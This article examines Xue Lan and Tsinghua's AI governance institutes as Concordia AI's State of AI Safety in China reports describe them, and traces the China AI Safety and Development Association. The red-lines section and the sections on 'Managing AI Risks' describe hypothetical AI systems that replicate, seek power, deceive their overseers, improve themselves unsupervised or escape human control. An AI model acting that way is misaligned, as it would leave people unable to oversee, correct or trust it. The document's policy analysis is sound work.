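# Xue Lan and Tsinghua's AI governance institutes in Concordia AI's State of AI Safety in China reports

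## Concordia AI's reports and the Tsinghua institutes

Xue Lan is a Chinese scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He directs two research institutes there, the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy (CISTP) and the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), and advises the Chinese government. Since October 2023, Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, has published a series of reports titled *State of AI Safety in China*, which include Xue Lan among the Chinese experts who worry about severe harm from advanced AI. Other researchers who study the same institutions see them mainly as a channel for foreign governments and scientists to talk to China. Both descriptions could be true, but how far each holds depends largely on who wrote it, what they set out to cover and which Tsinghua body they were describing.

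### Concordia AI

Brian Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI (安远AI in Chinese). He and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng discussed its work in Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Ng said the first report appeared after some influential people had responded to the launch of ChatGPT by casting AI as a zero-sum contest between China and the West, and had argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to do anything about them. The whole series examines how much China does care. Concordia AI has an interest in the answer because one of its three lines of work is promoting international cooperation on AI safety, which is easier to argue for if the Chinese side takes the risks seriously.

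In *The State of AI Safety in China*, the second of the reports, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) disclose that Concordia AI takes no money from any government or political group but has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They say that none of those dealings had to do with the report. Concordia AI also works inside the field it describes. It serves as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. It and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab have published a framework for managing frontier AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Xue Lan spoke at the forum that Concordia AI held in Shanghai during the 2026 World AI Conference. The reports therefore come from a participant with unusually good access, and they are unlikely to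 be harsh on the people Concordia AI invites to its events.

### The four editions

The first edition came out in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Tse shared it with other attendees. It is a prose report of about 160 pages on six subjects: domestic governance, international governance, technical safety research, expert views on AI risk, how Chinese AI labs govern themselves, and public opinion. Concordia AI knew of no earlier attempt to map the whole field.

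The second edition, of 14 May 2024, is a deck of 107 slides, mostly bullet points, that mainly tracks what had changed since the previous October. After an introduction on scope, it covers the same six subjects, then ends with two sections with resources and information about Concordia AI. The section on domestic governance starts with the statements of national leaders, then covers regulations, the ethics review system for science, voluntary standards and local policy. Ng (2024) based a talk, *AI Policy in China*, on this edition and similarly presented Chinese policy as layers that run from harder measures to softer ones. Concordia AI also keeps databases of governance documents and safety papers.

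A slide has room for little more than a person's name and title, and the 2024 edition lists Xue Lan as I-AIIG's dean among the people who signed a joint statement. An institute whose staff write about regulation and diplomacy could not qualify as a key group in the section on technical research, however influential it was, because of how the groups were chosen. Zhou, Ng and Tse collected papers on frontier models with substantial contributions from Chinese authors and took the last two or three names on each paper as the people who had probably guided the work. They counted a group as key if at least one of those people had three such papers. Eleven groups qualified, including Tsinghua's Natural Language Processing Lab and the conversational AI group of the Tsinghua computer scientist Huang Minlie.

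A third edition followed in 2025. Concordia AI released the fourth on 14 July 2026 with an interactive companion website, which Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad announced in the organisation's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. By then the report was one of several Concordia AI products. The organisation had also begun to test models itself on a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, and it launched the platform's second version on 19 July. The four editions of the report share a title but differ in length and format, so a claim about "the Concordia report" is unclear without the year.

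### What counts as AI safety

The 2024 edition covers what it calls frontier AI risks, a focus it takes from the Bletchley summit. It charts AI systems by how general they are and how much harm they could do, and includes two corners of the chart in its scope. The first contains highly capable general-purpose models, with GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and anything more advanced as the 2024 examples. The second contains narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. The report excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow systems of low risk. It also excludes the older language model GPT-3 as too weak.

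Zhou, Ng and Tse also excluded lethal autonomous weapons, to keep to non-military risks, and most of what English speakers call AI security: protecting model weights from theft, securing data, and guarding the buildings where companies develop AI. They kept the security topics that bear directly on severe harm. These include the use of frontier models for cyberattacks or for making biological and chemical weapons, and the robustness of such models to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make them fail.

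English distinguishes fairly clearly between AI safety, which concerns the harm that AI systems might do, and AI security, which concerns attacks on the systems themselves. Chinese has one word for both, 安全 (*ānquán*), so 人工智能安全 can mean either. Where a source is ambiguous, Concordia AI translates it as "AI safety/security". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 study, does the same in the titles it translates. The study looks for Chinese bodies that resemble the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States, which are government-backed organisations that test advanced models and work on standards. China had no such institute at the time. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-described counterpart, followed in February 2025. The study also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that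 the Communist Party's calls for "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI have historically referred to national security and sovereign control over the technology more than to the technical safety of the systems.

The word also covers political content. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-funded research institute, runs an evaluation platform called FlagEval with a category for "safety and values". According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, this category includes tests of whether a model slanders the Communist Party and whether it helps with crimes or cyberattacks. A standard for generative AI that a national committee finalised in February 2024 has the same mixture. It lists deception, self-replication and weapons as long-term risks but sets no concrete measures for them, while its content rules require a developer to check at least 4,000 samples of its training data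 and find 96 per cent of them compliant. The first draft of a more authoritative standard meant to replace it left out the long-term risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) discusses another set of standards, from March 2025, that also covers political content. It calls key parts of the state's view "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

A Chinese expert who calls for more AI 安全 has therefore said little unless they specify the harm they mean. For Xue Lan and his institutes, the useful evidence is a statement about a specific risk, such as loss of control or biological weapons. The word 安全 in the title of a talk or committee does not show whether it addresses such risks.

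### Xue Lan's posts

Xue Lan came to AI from science policy and crisis management. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, taught at George Washington University and returned to China in 1996, according to his faculty page, Tsinghua University's *XUE Lan*. He was dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2008 to 2018 and is now dean of Schwarzman College, which offers an international master's programme. The page's selected publications cover innovation policy, emergency response, influenza, air pollution and public administration, and include two articles about Chinese think tanks, but none is about AI governance. The list stops in 2019, the year before Tsinghua approved I-AIIG, so it doesn't cover his later work.

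His government posts are advisory. HKU's *Professor Lan Xue*, a biography for a 2026 conference on AI governance in Hong Kong, lists him as a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and as chair of the national expert committee on the governance of next-generation AI. He also lectured at study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, in 2003 and 2011. Both lectures came before Xi Jinping led the party and long before large language models, so they are evidence of his standing as a policy scholar but don't show that the leadership consults him about AI. Abroad, he is an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon, a non-resident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington and a member of the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration.

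### CISTP, I-AIIG and CISS

CISTP is the older of his two institutes and has the broader subject. According to Tsinghua University (2024), it was founded in 2003 with support from the Ministry of Science and Technology and is part of the School of Public Policy and Management. It has more than ten dedicated researchers and more than forty research fellows. They have worked on the national medium- and long-term plans for science and for education, on the revision of the Law on Science and Technology Progress, and with the OECD on a study of China's innovation policies. The institute's four research areas, which do not include AI, are the globalisation of science and technology, national innovation systems, science and technology policy, and education. CISTP also reports that central and Beijing leaders have commended its recommendations, but it does not name any policy that changed as a result.

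The same page, dated 28 April 2024, names Xue Lan as CISTP's director but gives no starting date. The HKU biography still lists him in the post in 2026. Neither page shows that he has led the institute since 2003.

I-AIIG is younger and much narrower. Tsinghua approved it in April 2020 as a university-level institute under Xue Lan, whose English title there is sometimes dean and sometimes director. According to its published overview, it aims to study the theory and policy of global AI governance, raise Tsinghua's influence and provide "intellectual support for China's active engagement in this arena". Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is honorary president. I-AIIG does not test models. Its research is non-technical and covers domestic and foreign regulation, with some work on how to promote China's AI industry. It also runs the annual International AI Cooperation and Governance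 Forum and holds events at international meetings, including an official side event it co-hosted at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* is the fullest outside description of I-AIIG's structure from this period. It identified institutions to examine partly through a systematic review of Concordia AI's publications, so agreement between the two on I-AIIG's importance is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent sources would be.

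A third Tsinghua body, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), is easy to confuse with I-AIIG. Xue Lan's official biographies list no post there. CISS works on international security, and AI governance is one of its four research directions. Its best-known contribution to AI governance is a dialogue on AI and national security that it organises with Brookings. The dialogue is Track 2, meaning that only people outside government take part. Participants have discussed principles for AI-enabled weapons and the role of AI in controlling nuclear weapons, and have drawn up a shared glossary of AI terms. Much of this work concerns military AI, which Concordia AI excluded from the scope of its 2024 edition.

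The three institutes share senior people, and I-AIIG has people in common with both of the others. Xue Lan heads both I-AIIG and CISTP. Liang Zheng, a professor in the public policy school, is vice dean of I-AIIG and deputy director of CISTP, according to I-AIIG's *LIANG Zheng*. I-AIIG's leadership page lists another vice dean who is also deputy director of CISS, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* names Xiao Qian and Fu Ying as people shared by I-AIIG and CISS. Crediting each institute with everything its leaders do would therefore count the same activity two or three times. A statement that Xue Lan signs as dean of I-AIIG is evidence about him and perhaps about I-AIIG, but not about CISTP's work.

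I-AIIG also has an academic committee, and several of its members are important to the debate over extreme AI risk. Its chair is Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2000 and left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004. He co-wrote "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", a 2024 article in *Science*, which I-AIIG's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao* lists among his publications. I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* also includes Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua dean and former president of the technology company Baidu; Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Zhang are the two Chinese conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings at which Chinese and foreign experts agree on joint statements. The committee presumably has an advisory role, and these four members have their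 main posts elsewhere, so a warning from Yao or Zhang does not commit the institute.

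## Concordia AI's account: Xue Lan among influential experts worried about AI

Concordia AI's evidence that Xue Lan worries about severe harm from AI is mainly an article he co-wrote in October 2023 and a joint statement he signed in March 2024. He repeats several of the same worries in his own words in a more detailed interview from July 2026.

### Where the editions name him

The executive summary of the October 2023 edition describes how worry about advanced AI spread among Chinese experts, but it does not name Xue Lan or his institutes. A few leading figures voiced concern as early as 2016, more academics began discussing it after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and by 2023 it was a common subject of debate. That year, several Chinese experts signed open letters about it from two American non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

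The spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* names Xue Lan only once. A slide in the section on expert views lists him among the "key signatories" of a statement from the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The others are Fu Ying, the leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zhang Peng, who runs the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, who signed in a personal capacity. I-AIIG appears only in Xue Lan's title and a list of acronyms, and CISTP does not appear at all. The edition does not describe either institute's work.

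*AI Safety in China #4*, a late 2023 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, identifies him as a co-author of the October article. *AI Safety in China #19* reported in 2025 that he had introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Concordia AI's review of 2024, which uses the same headings as the editions, repeats the Beijing red lines but attributes the dialogue to Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists and does not list the signatories.

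### The Beijing red lines

IDAIS first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. Its statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces, opens by warning that "uncontrolled frontier AI development" could pose unacceptable risks to humanity. The participants asked governments to agree on red lines and make sure any AI system that crossed one was shut down. They also wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level and require outside audits of them.

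The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of five red lines. Industry representatives and policy experts joined the scientists this time, and Xue Lan was one of the signatories. The 2024 edition lists the red lines as short labels. In AI safety research, the terms usually mean roughly the following:

- autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system copies itself, or makes itself or a successor more capable, without human approval;
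- power seeking: a system gathers resources, access or influence beyond what its task requires;
- assisting weapon development: a system helps people to make weapons, especially biological, chemical or nuclear ones;
- cyberattacks: a system attacks computer networks, or does much of the work for a person who does;
- deception: a system misleads the people who build or supervise it.

Replication, power seeking and deception are ways people could lose control of an AI system. Weapon development is mainly a misuse risk, and a cyberattack could result from either misuse or loss of control. The list is specific enough to avoid the ambiguity of the word 安全, since none of the five red lines is about political content or protecting a company's data. A person who signs it has endorsed a view about frontier AI risk. A regulator would need more than the labels, however. For example, engineers already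 use AI to write code for training other AI, and they could not tell from the phrase "autonomous improvement" how much human involvement they must keep.

According to the 2024 edition, the statement shows that a "small but influential group of Chinese experts" had reached a consensus with foreign scholars about how to avoid existential risks. The edition's executive summary leaves out the important qualification "small" and says only that "Chinese experts" had discussed red lines, so a hurried reader could think the agreement was much broader. The signatures are also limited evidence of consensus, because anyone who strongly objected to the text could have declined to sign it. They show agreement within a group that had come together to discuss these dangers, but not how many Chinese experts outside it agree.

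The edition relies on the signatories' titles to justify the word "influential". The Carnegie Endowment offers some outside support in Xue Lan's case, calling him "an important external adviser" to the State Council. That description does not establish how much his advice has changed policy.

Signing probably carried little political risk. Two months before the Beijing meeting, Premier Li Qiang was asked about AI governance at the World Economic Forum in Davos and talked about red lines that AI must not cross. The expert group added detail to an idea the premier had already endorsed in public. His endorsement makes the statement more acceptable in Beijing, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence of personal conviction than if the government had disliked the idea.

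### "Managing AI Risks" and the one-third proposal

The October 2023 article, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", had 24 authors, four of them Chinese: Xue Lan, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist at East China University of Political Science and Law. The 2024 *Science* article that Yao also co-wrote is a later version.

According to Concordia AI's summary, the authors warned that future autonomous systems could adopt harmful objectives, deceive people and gain influence in society until humans irreversibly lost control of them. The worst outcome would be "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity". The authors wanted governments to register frontier systems and test them for dangerous capabilities. They also wanted action on existing harms, such as misinformation and discrimination.

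Their most concrete proposal was that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethics. The first IDAIS statement had a similar minimum for "safety and/or governance research", and the 2024 edition attributes the proposal to both IDAIS meetings and the article. Concordia AI wrote that the idea of a minimum share had been almost absent from Chinese discussion before then.

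A third is much more than other prominent Chinese supporters of a minimum proposed. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reports that the investor Kai-Fu Lee proposed that a fifth of researchers work on safety, and that Ya-Qin Zhang suggested 10 per cent of capital. Zhang had co-written the article that asked for a third. He may have changed his mind or been describing a more realistic first step, but the gap is a reason not to treat every number in a joint text as each signatory's settled position. Xue Lan was one of 24 authors, so his signature does not show whether he argued for the one-third share or merely accepted it.

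Chinese public funding was far below that level. Sixth Tone reported Concordia AI's view that the state had not yet made a major investment in safety research. The spring 2024 edition found some progress, as the National Natural Science Foundation of China was taking applications for its first projects on value alignment, which means making AI systems act on human values. That programme had 3 million yuan (about $400,000), and only two of its six research directions involved safety. A larger programme had 20 million yuan, and one of its eleven directions was on safety. Xue Lan did not mention the one-third target in his 2026 interview, but the interviewer did not ask about research funding.

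### Xue Lan's own views in 2026

The interview appeared in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, at the end of July 2026, and Pekingnology (2026) translated it into English. Xue Lan divided the risks of AI into three kinds: malicious use or misuse; loss of control, which he called "the most concerning one"; and systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society. He thought the first two had already begun to emerge, but the third was only starting to appear because society had not yet adopted AI on a very large scale.

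The first two kinds largely overlap with the Beijing red lines, most closely on self-improvement. Xue Lan described a cycle in which AI improves itself "without any further involvement from human engineers", so that nobody could know how capable it might become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said. This statement is more useful evidence than his signature because he explained the danger himself, to a domestic audience, two years after signing a joint text that covered it.

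He also insisted that humanity "must retain ultimate control" over AI systems. He accepted the popular description of people and AI as partners, with neither the master of the other, but he expected disagreement over what partnership would mean for human control. His insistence on control does little to set him apart from the government, whose Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 already asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. His ranking of loss of control above the other risks and his specific worry about self-improvement are better evidence of what he thinks.

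Xue Lan was more guarded about stopping development. He noted that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. When the interviewer asked if a pause could work, he did not answer directly and instead talked about the danger of AI self-improvement. He took the worry behind a pause seriously, but the interview does not show that he supports one.

Xue Lan was confident about China's readiness to regulate. "No other country is as proactive," he said of its efforts to guide AI, and added that China quickly introduces laws and regulations when a problem emerges. Later in the interview he said that governance tends to lag behind technology because governments have to make laws carefully. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that China is quick compared with other countries. But while a quick response to a visible problem may work well enough for fake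 videos, it would come too late for the risk that worries him most, the irreversible loss of control that "Managing AI Risks" describes. He called advance preparation "essential" and said that past experience would not solve new problems, but he did not explain which Chinese rules would prevent a company from letting an AI system improve itself unsupervised.

He continued to attend expert meetings on the subject that year. In March 2026, he attended a meeting about a planned report on understanding and governing frontier AI risk, as an adviser to the World Internet Conference's AI committee (World Internet Conference, 2026). On 19 July he was in Shanghai for Concordia AI's Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. Wang and Gao (2026), in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, a state broadcaster's news item, list its main themes as monitoring frontier risks, managing emergencies in which AI agents escape control,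 and international approaches to risk management. Concordia AI later published takeaways from Xue Lan and four other speakers, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on open-weight models, recursive self-improvement and global governance. The headline groups the speakers and topics together, so it does not show what position Xue Lan took on any of them.

### Concern and priority

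It is reasonable to conclude that Xue Lan is worried about loss of control, but much less clear how high that worry ranks among the things he works on. He discussed loss of control as a danger in two of the nine parts of his *People's Daily* interview. Much of the rest was about China's international role, cooperation with developing countries and who should benefit from AI. The interviewer chose the questions, but Tsinghua I-AIIG's account of an AI governance forum shows a similar emphasis. It presents the draft of a World AI Capacity Index, which Xue Lan introduced, as a major highlight. Speakers at the forum emphasised help for developing countries and common international standards.

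The record of the companies whose staff signed in Beijing also shows that a senior person's signature is poor evidence of what an organisation will do. Zhipu later joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed those commitments had fulfilled them. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Zhipu (now Z.AI) and ByteDance, had released since 2021. The companies had published safety results specific to the model for only 31 of them, and for nine of those the results were available by launch. The companies could have run other tests privately. Xue Lan does not run an AI company, and Li Hang had not signed for ByteDance, so these figures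 are not a test of either man's sincerity.

A government adviser also has less freedom than a foreign academic to turn concern into public pressure. China Media Project argues that the Party's long-term aim of using AI as a source of national strength seriously constrains individual scientists and companies. When several American AI leaders renewed calls to slow frontier development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Channing Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Less than two months earlier, Xue Lan had discussed a pause seriously in the Party's own newspaper. He evidently had some freedom to voice the worry, but publicly calling for China to slow down would have put him at odds with the ministry.

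Another difficulty is that Concordia AI's choice of experts cannot show whether Xue Lan's position is typical of Chinese policy scholars, though it is a sensible way to find out who is worried and why. The section on expert views in the spring 2024 edition features people who warn about frontier AI or support measures against its risks, and no Chinese expert who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Concordia AI was open about a similar choice in its review of 2024. It cited limited data and space as reasons for focusing on experts who had expressed concern, and acknowledged that others disagreed.

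### Concordia AI's independence

Concordia AI had worked with Xue Lan's institute before it called him influential. In December 2023 it chaired a session on frontier AI safety at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, I-AIIG's annual event. Xue Lan was not among the session's thirteen speakers. Concordia AI (2023) reported that it released a draft report at the end of the session, titled "Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety" and written with I-AIIG and two other research centres, one at Tsinghua and one at Shanghai AI Lab. The spring 2024 edition, published five months later, lists examples of Concordia AI's work but does not mention this draft.

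Concordia AI has similar links with other people in the expert section. The edition singles out Gao Wen and Zhu Songchun, the director of an AI institute in Beijing, for raising frontier risks in venues close to the Party. Both had co-written a survey of alignment research in October 2023 with a team that included Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, two of the edition's three authors. Concordia AI hosted Gao Wen and Ya-Qin Zhang at its forum in July 2024. In these cases Concordia AI was assessing its own co-authors and guests, which is not improper in a small field.

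Concordia AI's reply is in the conflict-of-interest statement near the end of the 2024 edition. There the organisation acknowledges that it hosts forums, arranges lectures and advises on policy in China, and argues that this work puts it in "a unique position to understand and analyze" the subject. It also discloses its consulting fees and says it believes its findings come from objective analysis. The argument about access is fair, since an outsider would have struggled to gather so much material. However, the statement's specific assurance is about money from companies, and does not address the possibility that Concordia AI might overrate its own collaborators.

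The edition's less flattering findings are a better defence. It reported that China's top leaders showed no apparent focus on frontier AI safety, and that three Chinese labs which had published details of their safety measures seemed to have done little about frontier risks. An organisation that simply wanted to reassure foreigners would probably have left those judgements out. Any bias is more likely to affect whom Concordia AI selects and how it describes them than whether the events it reports took place. Xue Lan's signature and his co-authorship are on the public record. The Carnegie Endowment's description of him is more useful evidence that he is "influential", because it does not depend on Concordia AI's opinion of someone it works with.

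## The view that the group mainly represents China abroad

Concordia AI asked which Chinese experts worry about frontier AI. Another team of researchers asked which Chinese institutions a foreign AI safety institute should talk to, and came to see Xue Lan and his colleagues mainly as representatives of China in international discussions.

Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest began that work in October 2024 with *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. They divided the functions of the British and American AI safety institutes into technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation. I-AIIG matched them only on international cooperation, and Elmgren and Guest recommended it to foreign institutes only for that. They thought it played a significant role in bringing Chinese and foreign experts together.

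This was advice about whom to approach, so it is weak evidence of I-AIIG's standing in China. Elmgren and Guest explained that they gave less attention in their summary to cooperation within each country because such cooperation mattered less to a foreign institute choosing a partner. They also described Xue Lan and Fu Ying as well connected to Chinese policymakers.

In 2025 the two researchers and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, studied CnAISDA, the network that Xue Lan had introduced in Paris that February. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They found that CnAISDA's primary function at the time was to represent China in international conversations about AI, though they also expected it to advise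 the government. They thought the leadership probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, while the experts who built it seemed genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. On this view, Xue Lan can be sincerely concerned about losing control of AI and still be useful to Beijing mainly as a representative.

Elmgren and Guest worked on both studies, so the two are not independent. All three researchers also wrote the October 2025 article in AI Frontiers, so the three publications show how one team's view developed. Carnegie is not a detached observer either, because it co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai in July 2025 with I-AIIG, CISS, Concordia AI and two Oxford research groups, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

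CnAISDA's description of itself supports part of the team's finding. Before the launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) quoted the association's website, which said it was "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign institutions. This leaves little doubt that CnAISDA represents China, but whether that is its main role depends on what else its members do through it. The answer may be different for Xue Lan or I-AIIG.

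### The forum and the dialogues

I-AIIG's annual International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum brings together Chinese and foreign experts, officials and executives. Its theme in 2023 was a global framework for AI governance, and the speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Concordia AI chaired the session on frontier AI safety. The participants, who included Zhou Bowen, a prominent Chinese voice on loss of control over AI, and people from the American company Anthropic, discussed how scientists and developers could make advanced models safer and how countries could cooperate. In July 2024, I-AIIG also held a forum on frontier AI in Shanghai and a closed-door workshop for Chinese and American academics, executives and think-tank researchers.

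The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and Brookings began their dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019, six months before Tsinghua approved I-AIIG, and had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). A tenth had taken place by the start of July. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* names Fu Ying and Xiao Qian as I-AIIG leaders involved in the talks, but not Xue Lan. The dialogue is therefore good evidence that people around I-AIIG talk to Americans about security, but only weak evidence that Xue does.

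The spring 2024 edition of Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022 that focused on AI. Only two were mainly about frontier AI safety. For comparison, China and the United States alone had at least forty unofficial dialogues on all subjects. Most participants in the AI talks were foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer scientists, people from industry and specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

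The eight dialogues are a count for China as a whole, not for Tsinghua. Xue Lan's circle took part in one of the two frontier dialogues, IDAIS, and in the CISS–Brookings talks, which are presumably among the other six. The figure is also out of date. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* that the number of Track 2 dialogues had increased since 2023. An updated count would have to separate new dialogues from new meetings of existing ones. IDAIS, for example, met for the fourth time in July 2025 but is still one dialogue.

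*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the first two IDAIS statements as examples of unofficial (Track 2) work that informed later official negotiations.

### How CnAISDA came about

After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, it was unclear for over a year whether China would create one. Singer and colleagues trace the first public sign of interest to a Beijing conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after comments by MIT professor Max Tegmark. The next month, the Party's Central Committee set the goal of creating a supervision and regulation system for AI safety, but didn't specify which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the national institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent it.

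In November 2024 the American government convened an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco with ten founding members. Some Chinese experts joined the meetings as individuals, but China was not a member. DigiChina judged that the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason. The experts who wanted an institute could therefore offer the government a seat in these discussions, which it was likely to value.

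CnAISDA debuted publicly on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI summit. I-AIIG hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a state-backed laboratory led by Andrew Yao. Xue Lan presented the association as a network that would pool China's expertise and make dialogue with foreign safety institutes easier. Fu Ying promoted it at another event in Paris and in a Hong Kong newspaper. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described China's official delegation, under Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, as "quite low-key". Concordia AI noted that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association.

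The document CnAISDA shared at the launch contained six proposals, all about international cooperation and none placing specific requirements on Chinese companies. They would make the United Nations the central platform for consultation on AI governance, with safety institutes sharing their methods alongside it. One called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

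### A network with a Tsinghua address

Eight institutions make up the association:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which are state-backed laboratories;
- two think tanks under the industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and a centre for industrial development known as CCID.

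CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. At the launch, its website named ten experts but did not give their roles, so Xue Lan's part in Paris does not show that he directs it. Singer and colleagues thought that the network structure let the government avoid choosing among rival institutions. Canada, France and India have also built their institutes from existing organisations, so this structure alone does not make CnAISDA a diplomatic front.

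The group's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first and calls the body a "network". Singer and colleagues suggested the English order might be meant to stress safety to foreigners. The Chinese order also follows the Party's habit of pairing the two goals.

CnAISDA's relationship with the government has become only a little clearer. Fu Ying wrote that it had government support but did not say from whom. Singer and colleagues guessed that the support might come from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the commission, said publicly that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI called this the first such confirmation by an official. Huo's statement fits the guess but does not establish who gives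 CnAISDA instructions, if anyone does. AI Frontiers still described the relationship as ambiguous that October.

AI Frontiers called CnAISDA "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". It differs most clearly from the British institute in its resources. Britain gave its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, who test advanced models. In October 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It did not test models itself, although its members CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy all did. A foreign institute that wanted to compare test results would have to work with one of those members, and CnAISDA could at most make the introduction.

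### What CnAISDA has done since Paris

Singer and colleagues had named the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. CnAISDA organised a three-hour session on development and safety, in which Xue Lan took part. It was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. The head of CAICT warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

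The session also produced a revised set of voluntary company commitments, which CAICT and an industry alliance had first issued in December 2024. The new version included a call for companies to prevent risks "in frontier fields", without defining them, and added a promise to take part in international dialogues. Concordia AI reported that five companies had joined the original seventeen. AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek, one of the seventeen, was conspicuously absent from the second round. At best, this outcome partly met the test that Singer and colleagues had set. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and an official acknowledged the association, but the commitments were still voluntary and vague on the risks that most concern Xue Lan.

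A year later CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting at the same conference. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and South Korea and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao described a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xu Wei, Yao's deputy at a Tsinghua computer science institute, also spoke about safety benchmarks, and a Shanghai AI Lab researcher presented a scale for rating how mature an AI system's safety capabilities are. Xue Lan spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities.

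By 2026, CnAISDA had thus moved closer to technical work, and it promised to advance research on evaluating frontier AI. But the tests the speakers described belonged to its member institutions. The audience was partly foreign, and the same account again describes the association as representing China.

### Washington, New York and Shanghai in 2026

On 30 April 2026, Xue Lan spoke at a public meeting on Capitol Hill about existential risks from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired the meeting, and the other speakers were Tegmark, the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. The Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) says the four speakers agreed that AI could plausibly escape human control and that governments were not doing enough about it. Xue Lan proposed "safe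 zones" in which American and Chinese researchers would work together on safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks jointly.

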